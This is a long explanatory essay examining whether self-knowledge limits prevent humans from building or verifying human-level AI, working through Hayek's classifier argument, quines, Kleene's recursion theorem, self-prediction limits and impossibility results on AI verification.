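# Can humans fully describe human-level intelligence, and what follows for verifying AI?

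## The argument and its terms

The self-knowledge limits argument starts from the claim that no system can completely describe itself or its own capacities, and applies that claim to the human brain. Economists, physicists and philosophers have made versions of the argument since at least the mid-twentieth century, usually as the psychological claim that brains studying brains will always leave something out. Proponents extend it to artificial intelligence by reasoning that if people cannot completely describe human intelligence, they could neither build a machine that has it nor check one they were given. Human-level intelligence here means performance equal to a human's across the range of human mental tasks, though definitions differ on which humans and which tasks.

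Set out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Humans can study intelligence only with human brains.
2. No system can hold a complete description of itself.
3. Building a machine with human-level intelligence, or verifying that a machine has it, requires a complete description of human intelligence.

Therefore humans can neither build such a machine nor verify one.

If any one premise is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true for another reason. Different kinds of evidence bear on each premise. Whether a system can hold a complete description of itself is a question for logic and mathematics, and three theoretical cases test it: Friedrich Hayek's argument about a machine that sorts things into classes, programs that print their own code, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The premise that humans have only their brains to work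 with is about how people study things, and the design of a microprocessor by a large team is a good test of it. The evidence on whether builders and checkers need a complete description comes from engineering: expert systems, the wiring diagrams of a fly brain and a language model, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, and a 2026 benchmark that compares AI systems with people.

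### Pugh's saying and Gros's conundrum

The best-known version of the argument is a sentence that most people credit to the physicist Emerson Pugh: if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, "we would be so simple that we couldn't." O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the earliest printed appearance he could find to *The Biological Origin of Human Values*, a 1977 book by Pugh's son, George Edgin Pugh. The sentence appears at the head of a chapter, and George Pugh wrote in a footnote that he got it from his father "around 1938". The attribution is therefore fairly good, but the date is less certain because it rests on the son's word some forty years later.

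Other accounts are less reliable. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* dates the book to 1978, but O'Toole checked a paper copy of the 1977 edition. The biologist Lyall Watson was using nearly the same words by 1980 and often gets the credit. In *Comments on AI Quotes*, Smith takes the line from a Forbes list of quotations about AI and says Pugh worked at IBM for decades. SNAC's archival record, *Pugh, Emerson M*, puts him on the physics faculty of the Carnegie Institute of Technology from 1920 to 1965. Smith probably confused him with another of his sons, who did work at IBM.

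The sentence is a weak argument because it assumes, without giving a reason, that a brain's power to understand complexity rises with its own complexity but always lags behind it. The physicist Claudius Gros called the same idea the "complexity conundrum". Gros (2011), in *Emotional control*, started from the working hypothesis that higher intelligence needs more complex brains or software. He suggested that the complexity an intelligence can handle may always fall short of the complexity of the architecture that supports it. He labelled the conundrum hypothetical and called the question "handwaving", but allowed that it might partly explain why neuroscience and AI research had found so few overall principles.

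Gros did not think the conundrum would stop people from building human-level AI. Even if it held, they could proceed by trial and error, for instance with evolutionary algorithms (programs that vary candidate designs and keep the best), or by brute-force reverse engineering of the brain, if that is feasible. This contradicts half of premise 3, because someone who builds by trial and error must be able to recognise success but does not need a description of what they are building. Gros also inferred that the conundrum would rule out a runaway cycle in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, because it would apply at every level of intelligence. That seems too strong, since the machines could also use trial and error.

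The idea persists without much new support. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) argues that a brain studying the brain can reach only the conclusions a brain is able to produce, so humans cannot, "from certain perspective", understand humans. The paper then extends the argument to machines, a step it describes as argued "superficially". The biologist Edward O. Wilson, in a passage that the journal Daedalus reprinted in its issue *The Brain* (1998), reported that most brain researchers considered the view of the mind as too complicated to understand itself "unjustifiably defeatist". Wilson was giving his impression of his colleagues and did not claim to have polled them.

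People also tend to group a quite different claim with this argument. A 2008 blog post, *Cognitive Closure*, groups Pugh and Hayek with the philosopher Colin McGinn, but McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989) is about consciousness. It argues that human minds cannot form the concept of whatever property of the brain gives rise to experience, a limit McGinn called cognitive closure. He made no such claim about intelligence, and he held that even a large increase in general intelligence would not remove the limit, so his argument does not depend on complexity. It also has critics, and one reply is titled *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017).

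### What "describe" can mean

A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer follows step by step. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing defined in 1936, is a mathematical model of a computer that follows a fixed table of rules for reading and writing symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape. Charlesworth (2019) explains in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* that, given enough memory, any program in an ordinary programming language is equivalent to some Turing machine, so limits on Turing machines also apply to programs. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which a machine could derive theorems. The rules are exact enough that a program can check every step of a supposed proof.

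A description of a brain or a machine could be a list of its parts, the principle on which it works, a prediction of everything it will do, or a statement of everything it can do. These are easy to confuse, and a system can allow one kind of description but not another.

A complete description, in the strict sense, is a parts list that records every part and every connection between parts, in enough detail to rebuild the system. Someone could have one and still understand very little. A neuroscientist writing in Nautilus treats a connectome, a full map of the connections among a brain's neurons, as a base for understanding the brain, and doubts that understanding has so far kept pace with the size of the datasets.

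Hayek's term "explanation of the principle" means the more modest achievement of knowing how a kind of system works in general without being able to predict each detail. People may be able to explain the brain in this sense even if they can never list all its parts. Gros argued that the human genome has too few genes to specify many individual neural algorithms, so most of the brain's complexity must arise through self-organisation from a limited set of working principles, "possibly as small as a few hundred". He gave a couple of examples but no full list, so the number is a guess. If it is roughly right, the brain's size is a poor measure of how hard its principle is to understand.

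A complete description of a system's parts and the principle it works on may not let us predict its most interesting output, even if the system is very small. For example, a program could run through the even numbers from 4 upwards, test whether each is the sum of two primes, and stop at the first one that is not. A student could write it in a dozen lines and explain every line. The program will eventually stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and that conjecture had been unresolved for over 275 years when Charlesworth used it as an example.

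A recent defence of premise 2 also concerns prediction. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) starts from the point that a finite system can model itself only in coarse categories. Two different physical states of the system can fall into the same category and yet may evolve differently, so the system cannot always predict its own future from its model. This argument is reasonable, but it seems to have little relevance to building an AI. Two people who are equally good at algebra differ in many microscopic details of their brains, and a machine would not need to reproduce those details to match them at algebra.

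A description can also state a system's capacities, meaning what it can do across all situations, as distinct from what it is made of. "Human-level intelligence" names a capacity, so the argument's conclusion is about this kind of description. It is also the hardest kind to supply. No finite run of observed outputs amounts to it, and the Goldbach program shows that nobody can simply read it off a parts list. I suspect that much of the argument's appeal comes from a change in what "description" means. Premise 2 looks secure because of limits on holding one's own parts list or predicting one's own next state, but premise 3 uses "description" to mean a statement of capacities.

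The strictest standard in this literature comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that a person really understands something only after teaching it to a computer. Charlesworth adopts this standard and asks whether human cognition could ever fully understand its own inputs and outputs. He concludes that it could not, using a theorem about any entity that takes inputs and gives outputs. If no Turing machine can accurately simulate the entity, no program captures it. If one can, there is a method for turning the simulating program into a specific question that the entity cannot answer correctly, about whether a certain program ever stops. The theorem does not assume that people reason without mistakes, but it guarantees only a narrow gap, one arithmetical truth. A person with that gap could still have the full listing of the program that simulates him and know a great deal about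 how it works.

Charlesworth also notes that somebody who develops a machine-learning program, which learns from data, does not meet Knuth's standard. Programmers often use machine learning because they cannot say how they themselves do a task, such as sorting photographs. This counts against premise 3, at least where it concerns building AI.

### Whose brain?

Premise 2 is about a system and itself, while the conclusion is about humans and human intelligence. A neuroscientist who maps a volunteer's brain is not studying himself, so writing down what he finds creates no paradox of self-reference. In Charlesworth's theorem, the question that a person cannot answer correctly is about that person's own simulation, and the theorem does not rule out a colleague answering it.

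The theorem also applies to groups. Any finite group of people working together without outside help has the same kind of blind spot about a program that simulates the whole group. If the group is all of humanity, no one outside it is left to help. But this blind spot concerns a simulation of humanity's collective thinking, while a machine with human-level intelligence only has to match a human, which is a much smaller thing to describe.

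Versions of the argument that rest on size extend more easily from one's own brain to other people's. If a brain can only handle less complexity than it contains, as the complexity conundrum holds, then it can't handle a stranger's brain any more than its own, because the two are about equally complex. Extending premise 2 from "myself" to "human brains in general" therefore requires defending a claim about size. That claim depends heavily on premise 1, because a limit on what fits in one head matters much less if people can store the rest on paper, in computers and in other people's heads.

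### What "verify" can mean

Verification means establishing that a system meets a stated requirement by proof, testing or inspecting its internal workings. What a checker needs to know depends on the requirement.

A specification is a written statement of what a system must do, precise enough to check the system against. If verification requires a specification, the checker needs the specification and the system, but not a description of a human brain. The argument from the limits of self-knowledge is strongest when the specification requires human-level intelligence, because someone would first have to write down the full range of human capacities.

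Matching human performance is a different requirement from describing human intelligence, and it can be tested without a full description. An examiner can give people and machines the same tasks and compare the results, using the humans as the standard. Turing proposed such a test in his imitation game, which is based only on inputs and outputs. The results are evidence from a sample of tasks, and whether passing any such test is enough remains controversial. This is a general problem with samples, not one specific to humans studying human intelligence.

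A checker may also want to verify only one property, such as safety. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) define safety as a system staying within a desired set of states, and ask for guarantees that hold in the worst case, against an ideal adversary. Such guarantees require someone to specify which states are acceptable. That can be very hard, but it is not the same as describing intelligence, since a system could be safe without being intelligent, or the reverse.

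Rice's theorem is the survey's most relevant result for all three kinds of checking. Roughly, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that 100% guarantees of security are unavailable, and their table of results marks "unverifiability" as proved. Two neighbouring entries are less firmly established. The table marks as unproved, in its original form, the claim that humans cannot completely understand a fully accurate explanation of some AI decisions. Brcic and Yampolskiy also give only a proof sketch for a limit on self-awareness that they propose themselves, which is closely related to premise 2.

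Rice's theorem rules out a single checking method that works for every program. It still allows a proof about a particular program, especially one written with a proof in mind. The theorem applies to any checker that is itself a program, however capable, and to programs far simpler than a mind. Any limit it places on verifying AI would therefore remain even if humans understood themselves perfectly.

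## Hayek's sorting machine

The economist Friedrich Hayek tried to supply the reason that Pugh's saying lacks. In *The Sensory Order*, Hayek (1952) used a count to argue that anything that explains must be more complex than what it explains. His arithmetic is nearly right, but it doesn't support his conclusion. If it did, it would prove premise 2, for other people's brains as well as our own. Hayek also made a concession about machines that undercuts premise 3.

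According to *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva, 2015), Hayek returned in 1945 to a manuscript he had written as a law student in 1920. He did so partly to answer behaviourism, the doctrine that psychology should study behaviour without referring to mental states. A short version of the proof had already appeared in his 1943 essay on the social sciences. Lewis notes in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought* that Hayek added more comparisons between brains and machines in successive drafts of the book, as he took up ideas from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

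### The brain as a classifier

Hayek wanted to know why the world that people sense differs from the world that physics describes. Two white powders, for example, can look identical but react differently with an acid. He answered that the brain sorts incoming signals into its own classes. An event outside the body sets off an impulse in certain nerve fibres, which travels along their connections and sets off further impulses. Hayek called these further impulses its "following". If the impulses from two events have the same following, a person experiences the events as the same. Fibres that often carry impulses at the same time tend to become connected, so the sorting depends on the person's past experience. On this account, the redness of a red thing comes from where an impulse occurs in the network and what else it sets off.

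Explaining is sorting on a larger scale. The brain sorts a combination of events as a whole, which Hayek called building a model. For example, an impulse of class A might produce x when it occurs with o and p, but v and z when it occurs with r and s. A brain whose connections embody many such rules can work out what a combination of impulses will produce. It can also work out how the result would change if one element were different, which Hayek took to be the point of an explanation.

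A simple model fits many things but reproduces only a few features of each, while a more complex one fits fewer things more closely. Hayek reserved the term "explanation of the principle" for explanations that use the more general models, and contrasted it with explanation of the detail. Someone who understands clockwork, for example, knows how a mechanism can turn a pair of hands at constant speed. But that knowledge would not let them predict, before a particular clock was built, exactly how fast its hands would move or where they would point at a given moment. Strictly speaking, Hayek added, every explanation is only an explanation of the principle, because it covers a class of events and omits something about each one.

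People can usually add detail to a model until it is close enough for their purpose, but sometimes practical limits prevent this. Physicists may know exactly how waves form on water and still be unable to predict the shape of a particular ocean wave, because there are too many variables to measure. Hayek hoped that people would keep reducing such practical limits, but he used the count to argue that a brain trying to explain brains faces an absolute limit.

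### The count

Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of classes, or "heads", it falls under, and a classifier's complexity by the number of classes to which it can respond differently. Suppose the objects are counters, and each one is either red or not, round or not, and heavy or not. A counter falls under at most three heads, but a machine that tells all such counters apart needs a separate response for each of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. With n yes/no properties, an object falls under at most n heads and the machine needs 2ⁿ responses, so ten properties require 1,024 responses and twenty require 1,048,576.

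*The Sensory Order* appears to print the exponent as n + 1, and Gorazda (2013), in *Granice wyjaśnienia naukowego Część II*, repeats the proof in that form. This must be a mistake, since it would give sixteen kinds of counter when there are only eight. The argument still holds, because 2ⁿ is already larger than n.

The same pattern holds for attributes with more than two values. With m attributes of n possible values each, an object belongs to at most m classes and the machine needs nᵐ responses. In Hayek's simplest example, which has a single attribute, a machine that sorts objects by length must respond to many different lengths, although each object has only one.

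Hayek's other illustration is a calculating machine whose highest figure is 999,999,999. Counting zero as a number, 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers add up to that figure, and 499,999,999 pairs add up to the figure below it. Across every total the machine can show, there are 500,000,000 squared, or 250 quadrillion, such pairs, and that counts only additions. So the machine cannot show the number of different calculations it can perform. Hayek is right about that, but the obstacle is the width of the display. A clerk with a pencil could use the same machine to work out the eighteen-digit answer in pieces, and "500,000,000 squared" is a short description of it.

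A machine needs even more responses when the objects it sorts are themselves sorting machines. Eight kinds of counter can be sorted into a "keep" pile and a "reject" pile in 2⁸ = 256 different ways, so a machine that could tell all 256 of these sorters apart would need 256 responses. Hayek made this argument in general terms and concluded that no explaining agent can explain objects of its own kind or its own degree of complexity. Explaining the human brain in detail would take a more complex brain, which could not fully explain itself.

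The arithmetic in this last step is sound and has the same form as Georg Cantor's theorem that any collection has more sub-collections than members. It shows that a machine with one response for each kind of counter cannot also have a separate response for every way of sorting them.

### From sorting to explaining

Describing one brain is a different task from telling every possible brain apart. To describe any one of the sorters completely as a sorter, someone only has to record which pile each of the eight kinds of counter lands in. The description needs just eight entries, even though there are 256 possible sorters.

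Hayek's measure hides this because he scored the object as a single thing but the machine by the whole range of objects it can handle. The gap between 3 and 8, or between 8 and 256, comes from comparing a range with a single member of it. The measure also has little to do with how elaborate the machine is. A panel with twenty detectors, one for each yes/no property, and a lamp wired to each detector can show 1,048,576 different patterns. That number is its complexity by Hayek's measure, but the panel has only forty parts and a child could understand it.

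Hayek gave an answer of sorts in paragraph 8.77. He argued that a model must show how each element behaves in the present arrangement and how it would behave in many others, because the model's predictions depend on this. The model therefore has to cover a range of cases even when it describes a single object. This is a fair point about explanation, but a model can cover a range with a rule instead of a separate response for every case. The equation for a pendulum's swing fits on one line and applies to pendulums of any length. Hayek had described mathematical models this way a few pages earlier, as functions that give the values the parts will take in different circumstances. The object would also behave differently in other circumstances. If those possibilities count towards the model's complexity, they should count towards the object's too, and then the model no longer has to be more complex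 than the object.

A limit based on storage may still hold. A brain of fixed size probably could not memorise every connection in another brain of the same size and still have room for everything else it has to remember. But this argument does not depend on the count, and it concerns what one person can memorise.

### A simple computer with a long program

A general-purpose computer looks like a counterexample to Hayek's thesis. With enough memory and a long enough program, a very simple processor can simulate a machine with far more parts than the processor has, and predict what that machine will do in one situation after another.

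Hayek could have replied that a computer that runs any program was never simple by his measure. He measured a classifier by the number of different responses it can make, and such a computer can make an enormous number. He could also have insisted on counting the program and the memory as part of the apparatus, in which case the computer is no longer smaller than the machine it simulates. In general, a computer with limited memory cannot keep track of a machine that has more memory.

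Either reply keeps the thesis literally true but makes it less useful for showing limits on what humans can do. If a program on a tape counts as part of the computer, notebooks, libraries and computers should count as part of the human apparatus, which then has no fixed complexity and can grow to suit the task. If such external aids don't count, the bare processor is a counterexample. Gorazda points out a related shift in Hayek's text, from explanation as a model inside one person's brain to explanation as a theory, a set of sentences that people write down and share. The counting argument applies to the model in the brain. Science mostly consists of shared theories, and the proof doesn't limit how large those can get.

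### What Hayek conceded

Hayek concluded that people could not use a human brain to explain in detail how a human brain works in particular circumstances, or to predict what it will do. He thought they could still explain the principle on which the brain works, and he regarded his own theory as a sketch of such an explanation. They could also go on understanding each other, and to some extent predicting each other, in ordinary mental terms such as belief and purpose.

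In paragraph 8.81, Hayek wrote that the impossibility applies only if the human brain is itself the instrument of classification. It does not exclude the "logical possibility" that people who know the principle could build a machine that fully reproduces the action of the brain and predicts how the brain will act in different circumstances. He admitted that this might sound paradoxical, but in the next paragraph he denied that it was self-contradictory. He compared it to building a calculating machine to solve a problem that nobody has solved before. The designers cannot predict the answer, but they know it will be consistent with the principles they built in.

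*Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind*, a paper on the Cato Institute's website, credits Hayek with the claim that neither man nor machine can ever predict the human mind. But in *The Sensory Order*, at least, Hayek left open the possibility of such prediction.

This concession goes against the half of premise 3 that concerns building. Hayek had already argued that an explanation of the principle is within reach, and on his account it might be enough to build a machine that does everything a brain does. The concession also weakens premise 2. If the machine can predict what a brain will do, its builders can read the prediction, so the only thing still impossible is for an unaided brain to make that prediction.

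The concession helps less with verification. The designers of Hayek's machine know in advance that its results "will satisfy certain conditions", because they put the rules of arithmetic into it. That assurance doesn't automatically extend to a trained network, an AI system whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data. Nobody wrote its rules, so people have to find out some other way which conditions its results satisfy.

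### The mind as a whole

Hayek argued in paragraphs 8.83 to 8.86 that people cannot explain the whole brain by explaining it one piece at a time. A full explanation of even one mental process, such as recognising a face, would have to be entirely physical. It could not mention any other mental event without explaining that event physically too. On his theory, a mental event gets its character from its relations to all other mental events, so explaining one requires explaining the rest. This is why he called the mind a "whole" in the strict sense. Since people cannot explain the whole, they cannot fully explain any single process in it either.

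Hayek concluded that people will always have to settle for what he called a practical dualism. Mental events may be nothing more than physical processes, but those who study human action will always need mental terms.

Hayek gave no evidence that every relation matters. Taken strictly, his claim implies that learning one new word at least slightly changes the character of every other thought and sensation a person has. If most relations make a negligible difference, an explanation that leaves them out is only slightly incomplete. Engineers avoid the problem by designing parts that don't depend on one another's internal workings. Nobody designed the brain that way, so we need experiments, rather than a definition of "whole", to find out how far it divides into such parts.

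Later in the same chapter Hayek went further and called the idea of the mind explaining itself a "logical contradiction", for two reasons. First, to explain our own knowledge we would need to act on it while also having additional knowledge of what determined it. Second, a complete picture of the world would have to include a picture of itself, which would have to include a picture of that picture, and so on. The regress would be serious if a system had to contain a full-size copy of itself to describe itself, but programs can print their own code without containing one. The point about additional knowledge shows at most that some of our knowledge is unexplained at any given moment. People could still explain it later, or explain somebody else's knowledge.

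### Later assessments

Gorazda accepts the proof if a full explanation means a model that people can develop to any level of detail. In that case, the explaining apparatus must be more complex than its object. But he asks whether anyone needs a full explanation, since in practice people explain things by answering particular questions and do not expect an answer to every question they could ask. Explanation comes in degrees, as Hayek half admitted when he said that every explanation is really an explanation of the principle. Gorazda also points out that the proof assumes a brain built from on/off elements and would need revision if the brain works continuously. His question about full explanation is a good one, but he seems too generous in accepting the proof, since even a full explanation of one brain does not require an apparatus that can tell all brains apart.

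In the 1960s Hayek came to see his thesis as expressing a principle that governs all conscious processes, and he described Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems cannot prove, as "but a special case" of it. Lewis finds no mention of Gödel in Hayek's work before 1962, almost twenty years after Hayek's proof first appeared, so Hayek probably noticed the resemblance afterwards. Van Den Hauwe (2011), in *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism*, argues that the relationship between the two results is only an analogy or a metaphor. He also finds it "highly questionable" to read Hayek as denying that the mind is a mechanism. That fits the text, since Hayek's proof starts from the assumption that the brain is a sorting machine.

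In an unfinished paper, Hayek restates the limit for any system that works purely by cause and effect. Feser, in *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind*, reads the paper as a possible reply to the philosopher Karl Popper, who had told Hayek that no causal theory could account for human reason and language. Hayek argued that if the mind were a causal system, people would have exactly the difficulties they do have in explaining it, so those difficulties are no evidence against a causal theory. Feser objects that Popper was asking how a physical system could refer to anything at all, which has nothing to do with systems that refer to themselves. This is a reasonable objection to Hayek's use of the limit, but it leaves open whether the limit exists.

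The thesis's defenders are mostly interested in economics, and use it to support methodological dualism, the view that the study of purposeful human action needs different methods from the natural sciences. *The Anti-Naturalistic Legacy of Menger and Mises* (Szafruga 2019) holds that Hayek's theory of the senses gave this view a sound foundation. *Scientific hermeneutics* (2008) goes further, arguing that Hayek's scientific reasoning shows dualism to be logically necessary. *Austrian Economics, Evolutionary Psychology, and Methodological Dualism* (Vanberg 2005) instead questions dualism and finds in Hayek a way to study people's beliefs and purposes within natural science. *Hayek's Spiritual Science* (O'Shea 2020) reads Hayek as aiming throughout to replace positivism (roughly, the view that only scientific observation yields knowledge) with a metaphysical and spiritualistic philosophy of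 science.

Economists can reasonably keep talking about beliefs and purposes whether or not the proof is valid. They would have much the same reason to do so if the brain were merely very hard to explain in physical terms, as the weather is. That reason requires only a practical limit on explanation, which Hayek thought people could keep pushing back.

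## A program that contains its own code

Hayek's regress, in which a complete picture has to include a picture of itself, also appears in informal debate, often with a claim about resources. In the opening post of *Ask LW*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, the poster relays a religious friend's argument that people will never fully understand or replicate human intelligence, even if the mind is purely physical. The friend reasoned that a physical system would have to use its own resources to understand itself and could never have enough.

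The poster replied by imagining a much larger "co-brain" that consciously perceives everything the original brain does. The brain and co-brain together form a new system that nobody understands, so the poster adds a co-co-brain, and so on. The poster calls a system that can grow like this without limit "ω-self-aware", after the mathematical symbol for the first infinite number. The poster argues that denying that such a system fully understands itself would be like denying that we understand the natural numbers because we haven't written them all down.

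This mostly restates the regress, since the top brain in the stack never has anything above it. The comparison with numbers is more helpful, because people understand the natural numbers through a short rule, which is to keep adding one. If every co-brain works the same way as the last, as the poster assumes, one description of how to make the next would cover the whole stack without anyone having to build it.

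Several other replies argue that replicating intelligence doesn't require understanding it, since parents do it whenever they have a child. People also rarely understand things using only their brains. They write equations down and tackle them one at a time. Another participant grants that no physical system can simulate itself at full resolution, but points out that physicists understand a gas through a few laws without tracking every particle. This participant considers it an open question whether the brain has such laws.

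Only one reply addresses the regress itself. It asks whether the friend has ever written a quine (a program that prints its own source code) and what difference the friend sees between understanding a system and being able to specify it fully.

### How a program prints itself

At first sight a quine looks impossible. The Python program `print('hello')` prints the word hello, which is shorter than the program. To print the text of that program, a second program has to quote it, so the second program is longer still, and a third that quotes the second is longer again. None of them ever prints itself. This two-line program does:

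```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name `s`. In the second line, the `%` between the two names tells Python to treat the text on its left as a template and to fill the template's gap with whatever is on its right. Here both are the same stored text. Python then works through the template from left to right:

1. It copies out `s = `.
2. It reaches `%r`, which marks the gap and means "insert the value here, in quotation marks, as a programmer would type it". The value is the stored text, so Python inserts all of it. This completes the first line of the output.
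3. It reaches `\n`, the code for a line break, and starts a new line.
4. It copies out `print(s `, turns the double `%%` into a single `%` (the usual way to get a percent sign out of a template), and copies the rest. This completes the second line.

The output matches the program character for character. Python uses the stored text twice, first as instructions for what to write and then as data to paste in. The pasted copy contains its own `%r`, which Python does not fill in. Filling it in would paste in another copy with another `%r`, and the regress would start.

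The program is 40 characters long, counting the line break, and the stored text is only 20. The program contains enough text to produce the whole, plus an instruction for producing it, rather than a full-size copy of itself.

These two lines describe neither the Python software that runs them nor the computer underneath, so the description isn't complete. But the method extends to whole machines.

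### Kleene's theorem and von Neumann's machine

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which extends this kind of self-reference to any computation. For every task that a program can carry out on a program's text, there is a program that carries it out on its own text. The simplest such task is printing the text, and others include counting its characters, searching it for errors and running it.

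John von Neumann, a mathematician, used the same technique in the late 1940s to design a machine that builds a copy of itself. He had to address a concern much like Hayek's, that a machine must be more complicated than anything it builds because it needs both the plans and the equipment to carry them out. His design has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape describes, and a copier, which duplicates any tape. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the duplicate tape into the new machine.

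Now suppose the tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller. The machine will build another set of all three and give it a duplicate of the tape. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. This also answers the sceptic's objection, since the description covers the equipment that reads it and leaves out only the laws that all the parts obey.

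Living cells do something similar with DNA, which they use to make proteins and copy when they divide. The parents in the LessWrong reply therefore rely on a version of von Neumann's method. But a genome contains instructions for growing a brain and does not list an adult brain's connections.

### Defeating a built-in forecast

A program that has its own complete code still can't correctly forecast everything it will do. Suppose a programmer writes a forecasting routine that takes the text of any program and returns 0 or 1, according to which of the two it expects that program to print. Kleene's theorem then allows the programmer to write a program that does the following:

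1. Obtain its own full text.
2. Run the forecasting routine on that text.
3. Print 0 if the forecast is 1, and print 1 if the forecast is 0.

Either forecast turns out wrong. If the routine runs forever, the program prints nothing, but the routine has made no forecast. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that constructs a case that does the opposite of whatever a supposedly complete predictor predicts. More memory or a cleverer method would not help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the routine works. It does require the program to have access to its own code, which the regress was supposed to rule out.

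Anyone can still predict the program's output by running the forecasting routine separately. If the routine returns 1, the program will print 0. This second forecast succeeds because the program doesn't use it. Somebody could write another program that runs the second forecast and does the opposite. The same can be done to any forecaster, so none is right about every program. Rice's theorem, the limit on checking programs discussed earlier, rests on the same kind of reasoning.

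### Limits on self-prediction

Popper made an early version of this argument for physical machines in 1950. He considered calculators that obey classical physics, in which the present state of the world fixes the future. To predict its own future, such a calculator would need up-to-date information about its own state, but taking in that information changes the state. A second machine that can observe the first without disturbing it does not have this problem.

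In a paper on free will, Takács reports that Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's theorem. Takács concludes, much more strongly, that no omniscient predictor can exist and that scientific determinism is self-contradictory. The contrary program above is evidence against this conclusion. Its output contradicts the forecast it is given, yet every step it takes is fixed in advance and an outsider can easily predict its output.

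The physicist Donald MacKay applied a similar idea to human choices in 1960. Suppose a scientist can see the complete state of a woman's brain and calculates that she will order tea. MacKay assumed that any change in what someone believes involves a change in the brain. If the scientist tells her the forecast and she believes it, her brain is no longer in the state he used to make the forecast, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. The scientist can avoid this problem by not telling her the forecast.

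Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, objects that a forecast can allow for the effect of its own announcement, as engineers show by designing controllers that adapt to the results of their own actions. He is right that this sometimes works. If the woman orders whatever she hears she will order, a forecast of "tea" will come true. But no forecast would stay true once it was heard by a customer who always does the opposite. MacKay could also reply that even the agreeable customer would not be mistaken to reject the forecast, because it comes true only if she accepts it. Wolpert is harsher about a later version of Popper's proof, and calls parts of it "formally meaningless".

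*The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that an observer cannot tell apart all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This limit concerns the present rather than the future, and it holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance plays a part. For example, an observer might consist of three of the four on/off switches in a system. The system has 16 possible states and the observer has only 8, so at least two states of the system must leave the observer in the same state.

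This counting argument resembles Hayek's, but here it supports the conclusion, because the claim is about telling all the states apart. It depends on the assumption that the system includes something besides the observer. An outside observer with enough switches of its own could tell all 16 states apart. The argument doesn't apply to the self-printing program, because its text is fixed and it can print that text without measuring anything.

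Wolpert gives the most general treatment. He defines an inference device by its setup, which includes the question someone puts to it, and its conclusion, which is yes or no. A device can infer a quantity if, for every possible value, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" His later paper *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) describes the same requirement for a person making a prediction. The laws of physics must ensure that she correctly answers any question of this form that she considers, and her brain is part of the universe she is asking about.

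No device can infer its own conclusion, because one of the questions it would have to answer correctly is "Will your answer be no?" Whether it answers yes or no, it is wrong.

Wolpert also shows that for every device there is some yes/no question about the universe, which includes the device, that it cannot reliably answer. In his example, the answer depends on the device's own display. The laws of physics determine the set of states the universe could be in at one o'clock if the display reads "yes" at noon. The question put to the device at noon is whether the universe will be outside that set at one o'clock. If the display reads "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it reads "no", the universe will be outside it, so either answer is wrong. Unlimited computing power would not help, and neither would programming the correct answer into the device.

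A second device may be able to answer the question that defeats the first, so an outsider escapes this limit too. But two devices cannot both escape by predicting each other, provided that people can set each one up in any way regardless of how they set up the other. The proof is short:

1. If device A can infer B's conclusion, some setup of A guarantees that A gives the same answer as B.
2. If device B can infer A's conclusion, some setup of B guarantees that B gives the opposite answer to A.
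3. If people use both setups at once, the two answers must be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

These results need very few assumptions and don't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or any particular laws of physics. The drawback of this generality is that the questions a device can't answer are often ones nobody wants answered. Wolpert notes that the limits are often irrelevant when people care only about a specified set of questions. He also proves that for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it.

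Physics might still limit what outsiders can predict, for reasons unrelated to self-reference. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, treats it as an open question whether quantum mechanics restricts an outside agent's ability to scan, copy and predict a human brain. One possible obstacle is the no-cloning theorem, which rules out any procedure for exactly copying an unknown quantum state. Aaronson also distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating some brain-like entity that could pass Turing's test. A machine with human-level intelligence requires only the second, so it could be possible even if nobody can predict a particular person.

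### The theorem on limited self-awareness

Brcic and Yampolskiy's proposed limit on self-awareness depends on the regress. They define being aware of a process as observing it and having a model that predicts it. They argue that no process can be aware of itself. If one were, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would have to be aware of that awareness too, and so on without end, which would take infinite resources. They conclude that every agent contains internal processes it is unaware of.

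Three of the six assumptions support the regress: the agent has limited computing resources, every process uses some of them, and no process can use less than a fixed minimum. Without the minimum, each level of awareness could use half as much as the one before, and the infinite chain would need only finite resources, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1.

But the list leaves out the proof's key assumption, which is that each level of awareness is a separate process that requires its own resources. The self-printing program shows that the corresponding assumption about descriptions is false. It can produce all of its own code from its stored text, including the line that holds that text, without a second text to describe the first. If awareness is part of the process, as the proof supposes, a single model of the process might cover the awareness as well.

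The program isn't a direct counterexample to the theorem, because it doesn't observe itself running or predict what it will do. A defender of the theorem could argue that a program simulating itself from its own text keeps falling further behind, because each simulated step normally takes several real ones. Brcic and Yampolskiy also assume that awareness can lag behind a process only by a limited time, which would rule out such a simulation. But their proof sketch doesn't use that assumption, and a version that did would be about whether a system can keep up with itself in real time.

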